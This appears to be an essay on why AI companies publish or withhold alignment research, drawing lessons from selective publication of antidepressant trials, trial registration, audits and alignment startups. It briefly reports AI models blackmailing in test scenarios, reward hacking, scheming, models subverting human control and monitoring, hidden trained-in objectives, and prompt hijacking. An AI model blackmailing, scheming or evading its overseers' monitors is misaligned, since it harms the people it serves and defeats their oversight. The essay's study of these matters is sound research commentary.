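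A patented discovery still needs much more work to become a treatment, and most patents are worth little. Nobody could repeat this study for alignment, because companies rarely patent what they learn about it. Counting the papers that AI companies cite or the methods they adopt would be a poorer measure, and would miss anything they use without mentioning it.

### Why drug companies let scientists publish

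Public research is free to read, but a company needs absorptive capacity, the ability to recognize and apply outside knowledge, to use it. Drug companies are one of the best-studied examples of how to build this capacity. Cockburn and Henderson (1998), in *Absorptive Capacity, Coauthoring Behavior, and the Organization of Research in Drug Discovery*, found that companies gain access to public science by doing their own basic research and rewarding scientists who publish.

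Until the 1970s, companies found many drugs by trying thousands of compounds on animals, for example by injecting them into rats with high blood pressure to see whether it fell. This required little contact with universities. Then publicly funded scientists worked out how the body regulates blood pressure, and companies could look for a compound that blocked one enzyme. Access to the latest academic research became a competitive advantage. The most productive companies began to promote scientists partly on their reputation among outside researchers, which gave the scientists a reason to publish and to stay in touch with universities.

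Cockburn and Henderson suggest that publishing also helped managers evaluate scientists. As research became more specialised, managers found it harder to tell whether a scientist was doing good work, and other experts in the field could judge it better. Publishing may have saved money too, since scientists will accept lower pay for the chance to do interesting research.

Companies whose scientists wrote more papers with publicly funded researchers also did better at finding drugs. The working-paper version, *Public-Private Interaction and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1997), measured this by the number of important patents per dollar of research. It is unclear whether the collaboration helped, because academics may prefer to work with the best companies.

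AI companies have the same reasons as drug companies to let alignment researchers publish, but they lose more by it. A drug company can patent a molecule before publishing the science, so rivals still can't sell the drug. When an AI company publishes a training method, rivals can usually use it.

Drug companies were also much less open about whether their products worked, because publishing a failed trial of a drug on the market can hurt sales in a way that a paper about an enzyme rarely does.

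### The missing antidepressant trials

The clearest evidence comes from antidepressants. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about every trial it intends to use in its application. It must state in advance what it will measure and how, and later report the results by those methods. The FDA therefore has a list of these trials regardless of their results.

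*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used FDA reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials with 12,564 patients. Some of the reviews came from colleagues who had obtained them through freedom of information requests. Turner and his co-authors then looked for each trial in medical journals and asked the drug companies about any they could not find.

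| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgment | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94 percent) were reported as positive, but according to the FDA, only 51 percent of all the trials, published and unpublished, were positive.

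The 11 misleading papers highlighted a favourable result that was not the main outcome the company had specified in advance. Nine left out the disappointing main result, and two gave it less prominence. A reader could not have discovered this without seeing the original plan.

The journals also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. The drugs did help patients on average, but less than doctors had reason to believe. Their average advantage over a placebo was 0.31 standard deviations (a unit based on how much patients' scores vary) in the FDA's data but 0.41 in the journals, which is 32 percent higher. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11 to 69 percent.

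Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and authors had held back the failed trials or journals had rejected them. Both probably happened, and both were bad for patients. But journals could only reject papers they received, and the companies had an obvious commercial reason not to write up failed trials.

### Compulsory registration and reporting

Trial registration makes this kind of selection visible. Before a trial begins, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for it) posts the design and the main outcome in a public database. Anyone can then check whether results are missing or whether the published paper emphasises a different outcome from the one planned. Registration requirements took effect in 2005, and a 2007 American law also required sponsors to report the results of many trials.

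Publication seems to have improved since then. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47 percent, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs by the 2022 paper's count). The exaggeration of the drugs' benefits fell by half, from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations.

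Fifteen negative trials are too few to show that the new rules caused the improvement, and some companies or journals may have changed for other reasons. Selective publication also continued. Both positive trials of vilazodone, one of the drugs, appeared in journals, but none of its five negative trials did.

Many sponsors have not followed the reporting rules. The 2007 law effectively applied only to trials whose results were due after January 2018, according to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* by Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, which tracks compliance because the FDA doesn't do so publicly. In the Lancet in 2020, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues from the same Oxford group reported that sponsors had posted results on time for 41 percent of 4,209 American trials and had eventually posted them for 64 percent.

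In a 2018 BMJ study of European trials, Ben Goldacre and colleagues found that commercial sponsors had posted 68 percent of the trial results that were due, while noncommercial sponsors such as universities and hospitals had posted 11 percent. A large drug company has staff whose job is to satisfy regulators, but a university may leave the task to a professor who has moved on to another project. This counts against the view that universities are the natural home of open research. Academics may publish more freely than companies in general and still neglect results that won't help their careers.

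More recent European figures don't separate companies from universities, but they show poor reporting overall. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*, reports that sponsors posted only 48 percent of results within the legal time limit. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, cites an academic study that found that half of all European medicine trials breached a new transparency law. Twenty health groups wrote to the European regulator about this in June 2026, and the next month the regulator announced measures to improve reporting.

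The FDA occasionally enforces its rules on reporting trial results. In October 2026 it sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, for failing to report theirs (Russo, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, 2026).

The FDA has more power before it approves a drug than afterwards. It sometimes approves one on condition that the company carries out further studies. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, reports that hundreds of these studies are behind schedule. But RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) describes research that found companies had completed the follow-up work for nearly nine in ten of the drugs examined. Both findings can be true if companies usually complete the studies but finish them late.

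### Which of these conditions alignment research has

Drug research has a regulator that demands evidence before a drug can be sold, outcomes that researchers can measure, and strong patents. Alignment research has weak evidence requirements, outcomes that are hard to measure, and almost no patent protection.

The regulator matters most. A drug company pays for large trials because it can't sell the drug without them. Some governments examine AI models before release, but none requires a developer to prove in agreed tests that a model is aligned. If one did, companies would have a commercial reason to pay for alignment research that customers don't notice. The FDA's list of trials also allowed Turner and colleagues to discover what was missing. No comparable list exists of AI companies' safety tests, so outsiders can't tell what share of unfavourable results the companies withhold.

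A regulator needs something to measure, and finding it is harder for alignment than for drugs. Cancer researchers can count how many patients are alive after five years. Alignment researchers mostly rely on something like a surrogate endpoint, an indirect measure used in place of the outcome itself, such as how often a model blackmails somebody in a fictional dilemma. Surrogates can be misleading. For example, prostate cancer patients with more extensive disease tend to have more of a certain protein in their blood, but a drug that lowers the protein may not help them live longer. Anthropic's blackmail test was similarly misleading for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

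Doctors came to trust blood cell counts in leukaemia because the counts closely tracked survival. Alignment researchers can check some of their tests against how models behave in ordinary use, but they can't yet do this for the case that worries them most, a system capable enough to deceive its testers. Until they can, a government would find it hard to copy the vaccine contracts by promising to buy a solution to alignment, because buyer and seller would have to agree on what counts as a solution.

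Alignment research lacks patents, which makes the drug industry's division of labour harder to reproduce. A startup that develops a university's discovery further may have nothing to sell that a frontier company couldn't copy. Universities would then have to pass their work directly to frontier companies, which would need their own researchers to use it.

Registration depends much less on these conditions. An AI company could record which model it will test, what it will measure and what result would count as a failure, then publish the outcome whatever it is. This would be impractical for every experiment, since researchers may run thousands of small tests in a week, but more reasonable for the tests a company cites when it releases a model. The company might have to keep the exact questions private so that they don't end up in training data, but it could deposit them with an outside body.

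Experience in medicine suggests that such a scheme would need enforced deadlines and penalties. It should also cover universities and nonprofits, which have their own reasons not to publish disappointing results.

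## What AI companies publish and what they keep

AI companies don't have to register their alignment research the way drug companies must register clinical trials, so outsiders must infer their publication norms from a few official statements, a newspaper investigation, and remarks by current and former employees. This evidence shows that companies keep some safety research private, but not how much.

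### Official policies and staff accounts

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that it expected to publish less over time because of safety and security concerns, but that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish work that makes AI models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up the field. Neither statement obliges the company to publish any particular alignment result. Both also depend on separating safety research from capability research, which was hard to do with RLHF.

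The best-documented restrictions are at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced stricter vetting of papers to protect its competitive edge. The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) says that researchers needed several approvals to publish and that certain papers had to wait six months. The blog post *On closed-door AI safety research* says the six-month embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI.

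The scientists were anonymous, but seven accounts are decent evidence for rules this specific. It is less clear how much the rules affect alignment research. An interpretability paper might not count as strategic, but a test that made Google's Gemini look less safe than a rival's model would probably face more resistance. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed worse. They said it had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so embarrassment to Google can't have been the only motive. The rules don't stop every unflattering result, since Google published its accidental training penalty in 2026.

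Newer evidence about DeepMind is mostly anecdotal. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported on a related dispute after reviewing an employment contract and interviewing two current workers. Some London staff have contracts that forbid them to criticise Google even after they leave, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Google says it doesn't enforce this against former employees and has changed its terms for new employees, but staff want the clauses deleted from existing contracts. The clauses could discourage someone from mentioning a worrying result that Google had declined to publish.

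Current and former OpenAI employees give conflicting accounts of how freely the company publishes safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety but "most of the work which is done isn't published." Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that most of its research on existential risk is published, though he added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said that the number of required approvals had grown and that it was much harder to publish work about a problem without offering a solution.

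French-Owen and Gao may both be right. French-Owen wrote mainly about practical safety work, such as preventing hate speech and stopping attackers from hijacking a model with hidden instructions. Much of that work is engineering, which companies rarely write up. Gao discussed a smaller body of research closer to alignment.

Evidence about Anthropic is the thinnest. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that an unnamed employee said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, although it didn't publish everything. A second employee said more recently that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed the usefulness of a paper against the effort of writing it. Both were describing their own employer, and neither account includes a written rule that outsiders could check.

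### What companies publish most and least

The companies' published papers are easier to study than their rules. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or at one of six American universities. The researchers used a language model to help classify the papers and counted 1,178 on safety and reliability. Of these, 383 came from companies (about 15 percent of the companies' papers) and 795 from universities (about 12 percent of the universities' papers).

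The category is much broader than alignment and includes subjects such as bias. Within it, the companies focused on alignment methods such as RLHF and on testing, mostly before a model's release. Universities did most of the influential work on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords to find neglected subjects. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of academic papers dealt with the high-stakes areas on their list. In the table, a paper with authors at several institutions counts as a fraction of a paper for each institution.

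| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and reward hacking | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |

Companies wrote about 30 percent of these papers but 46 percent of those on accuracy, which covers coding errors and false statements that a model presents as fact. They wrote only about 14 percent of the papers on medicine and misinformation. This fits the argument that companies study what customers notice.

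The subjects closest to alignment fit this pattern less well. Companies wrote 27 percent of the papers on persuasion, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), close to their overall share. Both groups published few papers with these terms in the title or abstract.

These comparisons are rough because many of the numbers are small and a keyword search misses papers that use other terms. The sample also has gaps. Strauss and colleagues had to collect Anthropic's papers from its website because their main database contained none, and they seem to have missed the full version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on RLHF, which has about 13,000 citations. They want companies to release more data on how people use AI products, and most of the neglected subjects concern such use. Their data suggest, however, that companies publish a good deal on alignment.

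An earlier review of papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 counted 80 on safe AI development. Few or none were on model organisms, the safety of interacting AI systems, or systems designed to be safe from the start. The reviewers doubted that companies would gain much more incentive to study these subjects. They were too pessimistic about model organisms, at least at Anthropic, which published a study in 2025 where teams of researchers tried to uncover a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model.

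*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) is a more recent count by a blogger, who had a language model judge from titles alone whether publications were about safety. The sample was 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic, and 233 papers from DeepMind, whose index starts only in 2023. Safety's share rose at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, but fell steadily at Anthropic.

The decline in Anthropic's share of safety posts doesn't necessarily mean that it does less safety research. The blogger suggests that the company may be writing more about its products, which would lower the share even if the number of safety posts stayed the same. A blog post on a company's front page also isn't equivalent to a paper in an index, so comparisons between the companies mean little. The blogger includes one anecdote about DeepMind, whose safety researchers seem to report more difficulty getting resources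 or permission to publish.

### Why papers can't show what is missing

These counts cannot show how much research a company withholds, because outsiders do not know how much it does in total. A company that finishes 100 safety projects in a year and publishes 40 has the same count as one that finishes 40 and publishes them all. If the first company publishes only 30 the next year, it may have tightened its publication rules, or it may have done a quarter less research.

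Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public AI research declined across companies and universities between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The restrictions reported by the Financial Times could explain DeepMind's decline, but so could its change from a research laboratory into the developer of Gemini, which would have left scientists less time for papers.

The unpublished work probably also differs from the published work. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of how people develop and use safety tests, participants from industry said they rely heavily on internal tests. Companies often update these with records of real use and findings from staff who try to make a model misbehave, but they rarely share the tests or let outsiders examine them.

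*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) describes a similar bias in computer security. An academic who finds a way to attack a model can publish it, while a company that blocks the attack has little reason to explain how. The literature then contains many attacks and few defences, even if companies have working defences. Alignment researchers who see a gap in the literature can't tell whether nobody has tried to fill it or several companies have already done so in private. They may waste years repeating the work, or avoid an important question because they wrongly assume that companies have answered it.

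### Safety knowledge as a competitive advantage

A company may keep a safety method private because the method improves its product. A technique that reduces reward hacking also makes a coding assistant more useful, and business customers may pay extra for the model with the best reputation for safety.

Companies that develop self-driving cars already treat safety knowledge as a private advantage rather than a public good, according to twelve employees interviewed by Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues for *My Precious Crash Data* (2025). The employees work with records of crashes and near-crashes, which other companies could use to prevent similar accidents. One called the data "the new gold", because the first company to develop a solution can be the first to market. The records are also expensive to prepare and can reveal how a company's models work. Even sharing them within a company was politically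 difficult.

Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common this attitude is, but the companies' behaviour is consistent with it. They rarely share more than the law requires, and the datasets they release contain mostly ordinary driving.

The comparison with alignment is imperfect. A company can lose its permit if its self-driving car crashes, so safety knowledge has obvious commercial value. AI companies can sell a model without proving that it is aligned, which should make them less protective of alignment research for now. If governments began to require such proof, companies would have more reason to keep the research from rivals, since the first to provide it could sell its model while the others waited.

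### Embarrassment, effort and danger

A company may also withhold research to avoid embarrassment, even if it would gain nothing from using the result itself. A paper on an unsolved problem can alarm customers and regulators. If a company publishes a method that works but costs too much to use, critics may ask why the company doesn't use it. There is a worrying precedent in the technology industry. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) recounts that four Meta employees gave Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children. According to the same paper, companies sometimes avoid studying a harm they suspect, so they have no findings to hide.

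A more ordinary reason is that turning an internal result into a good paper can take weeks, and a safety team preparing for the next model may not have the time. Many unpublished results are also only small improvements on known methods. *On closed-door AI safety research* raises concerns about deliberate hoarding but says that benign reasons like these probably explain most unpublished safety work. That seems plausible, although nobody has measured it. Publishing short research notes would reduce the effort, but it wouldn't make companies more willing to share embarrassing results.

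Some details are dangerous to publish. Instructions for getting past a model's safeguards could help criminals, and so could the full results of tests for whether a model can assist with biological weapons. Publishing alignment tests may also make them less useful for testing later models. Some researchers worry that reading many descriptions of misaligned AI will make a model more likely to behave that way. Anthropic's explanation of Claude's blackmail gives this worry some support, but a developer could filter such texts out of its training data.

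The danger of publishing a study rarely justifies withholding all of it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that drug companies publish trial plans and side effects without publishing how they make the drug. It proposes the same division for AI research. Exploratory work would face few requirements, and claims that inform a decision to release a model would face the most.

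### MIRI's secrecy

Safety research can also help others build more capable AI, which worries some researchers with no commercial interest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was for years the best-known institution for mathematical alignment theory. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

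MIRI feared that a clearer understanding of how minds work would let others build powerful AI sooner, before anyone knew how to align it. It also believed its researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to ask at every step whether an idea was safe to share. They would also save time by not having to explain unfinished ideas to outsiders.

Two years later MIRI said the research it had started under this policy had largely failed, and it later turned mainly to policy and public communication. Outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy prevented any harm, or whether critics would have found the flaws sooner if they had seen the work. Donors had to trust the researchers' own judgment of their progress.

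A nonprofit host removes the commercial motive for secrecy but not the fear that publishing will help capability research. Companies can cite that fear too, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it is their real reason.

### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Companies that won't publish a result may still share it with each other. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the Forum announced an information-sharing agreement that covers "threats, vulnerabilities, and capability advances unique to frontier AI." The agreement doesn't appear to cover methods for making models safer. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that very little is public about how the sharing works.

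The clearest example so far concerns a shared commercial threat. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who train models on the outputs of American ones. Each company gains when the others help it spot copying, and loses nothing by helping them. An alignment method that attracts customers is harder to share because the company that found it would lose its advantage by doing so.

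The Forum could in principle overcome free-riding if its members agreed in advance to split the cost of a safety technique. Its AI Safety Fund, which supports independent research, already spreads some costs this way. But if findings circulated only among members, university researchers would still have to do without them.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own alignment tests on each other's models. This arrangement was better for outsiders because each company had a reason to look for faults and both published their findings. By September 2026 OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, its policy chief said in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

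### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and Felstead argues that fear of it may deter even legal cooperation on safety. The rules have become less clear. The Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors just before leaving office, and in February 2026 the two antitrust agencies asked for comments on possible new ones, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics notes that the companies fighting model copying weren't sure what they could lawfully tell each other.

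The loudest dispute of 2026 was about slowing AI development, not sharing research. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. That suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to delay new models limits what customers can buy and could protect today's leaders.

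Sharing alignment research raises much smaller antitrust problems, provided that companies don't also discuss prices or release dates. Since 1984, American law has reduced the antitrust penalties for joint research ventures that notify the government. Miller, a lawyer, concludes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than one might think from the argument over an exemption. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) favour a bill that would protect cooperation on AI security risks. Clearer guidance would cost little and might reassure cautious company lawyers.

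But antitrust law can't explain why a company keeps a result from the public, because deciding on its own to publish doesn't involve an agreement with anybody.

### Legal duties to disclose

Some governments already require AI companies to disclose information about their models. Felstead notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report on them. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model, and to notify the state of serious incidents. The law lets developers redact trade secrets. New York passed a similar law.

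These laws can give alignment researchers useful test results, and they make late or missing reports easier to challenge. Sixty British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind in 2025 of breaking a voluntary pledge by delaying its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). But the laws mainly concern the risks of particular models, so a company that found a better way to detect deception could obey all of them without disclosing the method.

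A legislature could require companies to publish the research itself. It would first have to define safety research, and companies could respond by giving projects different names or never writing them up. Judging by the self-driving car industry, they would also disclose as little as possible. Sandhaus and colleagues found that the crash reports regulators demand often lack the detail that engineers at other companies would need to learn from them.

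Compulsory disclosure could reduce research. If a company must publish every worrying result and may be sued over it, its safest course is to avoid research that might produce one. Strauss and colleagues propose legal protection for companies that disclose, similar to the rules for banks. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the government, but customers can't sue them for reports made in good faith, and the reports stay confidential.

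Scientific conferences could apply some pressure without a new law. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that the conference ask companies either to give enough detail for others to check a safety claim or to narrow the claim. Companies have some reason to comply, because peer review gives their work credibility that their own websites can't. But they could instead stop submitting, and much alignment research already appears first on company websites.

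### Confidential outside audits

An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement could examine research that a company doesn't want to publish. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that auditors could then certify companies that share enough of their important safety work. Strauss and colleagues propose something similar for data on how people use AI. Academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would get deeper access, and regulators could demand the rest.

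In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that some of the audits are to be independent and that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. But an audit of safety controls wouldn't necessarily cover unpublished research.

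An auditor could fill the biggest gap in the evidence by showing whether a drop in papers came from less research or more secrecy. Each company would give the auditor a list of its completed safety projects. The auditor would publish only the number of projects, the share published within a year, and the broad reasons for withholding the others, which would reveal no methods or dangerous details. Companies might leave embarrassing projects off the list, so the auditor would have to check it against computing records and talk to staff.

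An audit would still not give other researchers the withheld results, so it is a poor substitute for publication when a finding could make every company's models safer. It would also depend on employees feeling free to speak, which OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers may have made less likely.

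## Startups that sell alignment research

Some of the outside groups that could audit AI companies are also companies. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four groups would examine its models from the inside. Two of them, Goodfire and Apollo Research, are startups with investors.

A startup pays for its early years by selling shares, often to venture capital funds. These funds expect most of their companies to fail, so they look for ones that could become worth many times what they paid. An alignment startup therefore has to find research that customers will buy in large amounts. It usually has to do so without the strong patents that help biotechnology startups.

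### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire is an interpretability company in San Francisco. Its main product, Silico, is software that helps engineers look inside a model, find the cause of a fault and correct it. According to the research firm Verdantix, individual researchers can download Silico, and companies can run a version on their own computers. Goodfire also does some consulting.

In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* (2026), Goodfire names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, among its partners. Several of them want to learn what a scientific model has discovered. Goodfire reports that it examined a biological model built by the company Prima Mente and found a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. It also reports halving the rate at which a language model made things up.

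Investors have paid a lot for a share in this business. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, according to Pillsbury (2025), the law firm that advised it. Ten months later, Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform*, 2026).

In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for at least four times that valuation. OpenAI's leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times during the summer, while OpenAI staff tried to understand how their AI had caused security breaches. Mowshowitz (2026) relays in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable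 if it wasn't acquired.

OpenAI's interest is better evidence of demand than a founder's forecast, but it doesn't show that Goodfire has a profitable business. Goodfire gave no revenue figure when it announced its $150 million. OpenAI may also have wanted Goodfire's staff more than its product. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in the work of one Goodfire researcher, Nick Cammarata, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

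### What Goodfire publishes and what it keeps

Goodfire publishes a lot of research. In June 2026 alone, it released work on predicting what a model will learn from a dataset and on telling when a model suspects that someone is testing it.

In September Ai2, a nonprofit that releases its models along with their training data, described how Goodfire had used them to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Anthropic had needed private records to trace Claude's blackmail, but Ai2's materials were public, so Goodfire could do similar work from outside, and a university group could have too.

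Cammarata's work drew the most attention. Many researchers believed that single neurons respond to unrelated things, which would make a model very hard to read. In a post, he argued that they had misread the neurons. One neuron in an old image-recognition model responded to both cars and cats, and he concluded that it was detecting a V shape common to both. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) relays the reaction from MIT Technology Review. Some researchers called the post historic. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how top models work inside.

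Goodfire has also published measurements from language models. In one result, summarised in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activity in a model made its predictions only 2.9 percent worse. The blogger admired the work but noted that nobody outside the frontier companies knows whether it applies to those companies' private models.

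Optimism about interpretability helps companies that sell it, so they have a reason to publish encouraging results first. But Goodfire's critics could challenge Cammarata's argument because he had made it public.

It is harder to tell what Goodfire keeps private. Its funding announcement describes the platform but gives no rule for which findings the company will publish. A reasonable guess is that Goodfire gives away general findings and keeps the software that makes them easy to apply, along with what it learns about customers' models. The OpenAI project fits this guess, since Goodfire will publish some findings but the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the project looks a lot like contract work.

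### How a startup makes money from alignment

Selling a tool solves part of the problem in the earlier example, where none of three companies would pay 10 alone for a technique worth 6 to each. A startup could develop the technique for 10 and charge each company 4, taking in 12 for a profit of 2. Each customer would also come out 2 ahead. Because the startup doesn't compete with its customers, it has no reason to keep the technique from any of them. But if one company built its own version from the published paper, the startup would take in only 8 and lose 2. It therefore has to offer something harder to copy than an idea, such as software that already works on very large models.

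A testing service charges a developer for examining a model, usually before release. It needs little money to start, but each new customer requires more skilled staff, which makes it less attractive to investors. A monitoring product tracks AI agents while they work and alerts someone when an agent misbehaves. Customers pay for as long as they use agents, so sales can grow much faster than the startup's staff.

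The startup can also sell itself to a larger company, even if it has hardly any customers. This has happened in the related field of AI security, where Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024 and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera in 2025.

Customers are likely to pay for some kinds of alignment research and not others.

| Kind of research | Likely customers | What they would buy | What would probably go unsold |
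|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Almost none | Occasional advice | Definitions and proofs |
| Training methods | Companies that adapt models for their own use | Fewer errors that users notice | Ways to prevent failures nobody can see yet |
| Interpretability | Model developers and scientists | Tools for finding faults, scientific discoveries | General findings about how models work |
| Independent testing | Developers and large buyers of AI | Reassurance, or tests that a regulator or buyer requires | Unwelcome results that the public can read for free |

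Interpretability probably has the best commercial prospects of the four, since the same tools can help both drug researchers and alignment researchers. Frontier companies do most of the work on training methods in-house. Testing could become a much larger business if governments required it.

### Why Apollo Research became a company

Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, which means secretly working against the people who are supposed to control them. It started in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles money and legal duties for a new project. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose (Apollo Research, 2026).

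Apollo gave three reasons for being a company rather than a nonprofit. It said demand for its research and testing was growing quickly and would be hard to meet at scale as a nonprofit. It also said safety research needed to become much larger, which would be easier for a company. Finally, it expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to shape it. Only the claim about growing demand describes something that had already happened, and Apollo published no sales figures to support it.

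The new company raised money from investors and set up a separate team to build products, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents. Philanthropy still pays for some of its research and its governance work. The company also had to buy the nonprofit's intellectual property, at a price set by an outside firm. When it announced the change, Apollo hadn't settled the nonprofit's future, but it planned to spend the remaining money on the original mission.

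Apollo Research's project with OpenAI shows what access a startup can get. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside the company, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). They will investigate whether training rewarded models for subverting human control, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI's monitors would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

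These are better terms than most outsiders get, but Altman had promised more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the project with his earlier pledge of "employee level" access. In early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the project, which may prevent a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo's public statement is some evidence that having investors hasn't made it timid, but the narrowing shows that OpenAI still controls what Apollo can examine.

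### Safe Superintelligence

After leaving OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. The founders said the company's first product would be a safe AI system far more capable than people. They planned to sell nothing before then, to protect the research from short-term commercial pressure.

Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a reported valuation of $5 billion, and by April 2025 it had raised about $2 billion more at a reported $32 billion. It had no product, so the rise in valuation reflects what investors expected of Ilya Sutskever and his team.

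The company has no customers, so it faces no pressure to meet product deadlines, but it also has no customers to show whether its methods work. It had published almost nothing about its research by late 2025, so other scientists couldn't check the methods either. Its investors get their return by owning part of a superintelligence, which gives the company as much reason to make AI more capable as to make it safe. Few founders who wanted to study only alignment could raise money this way.

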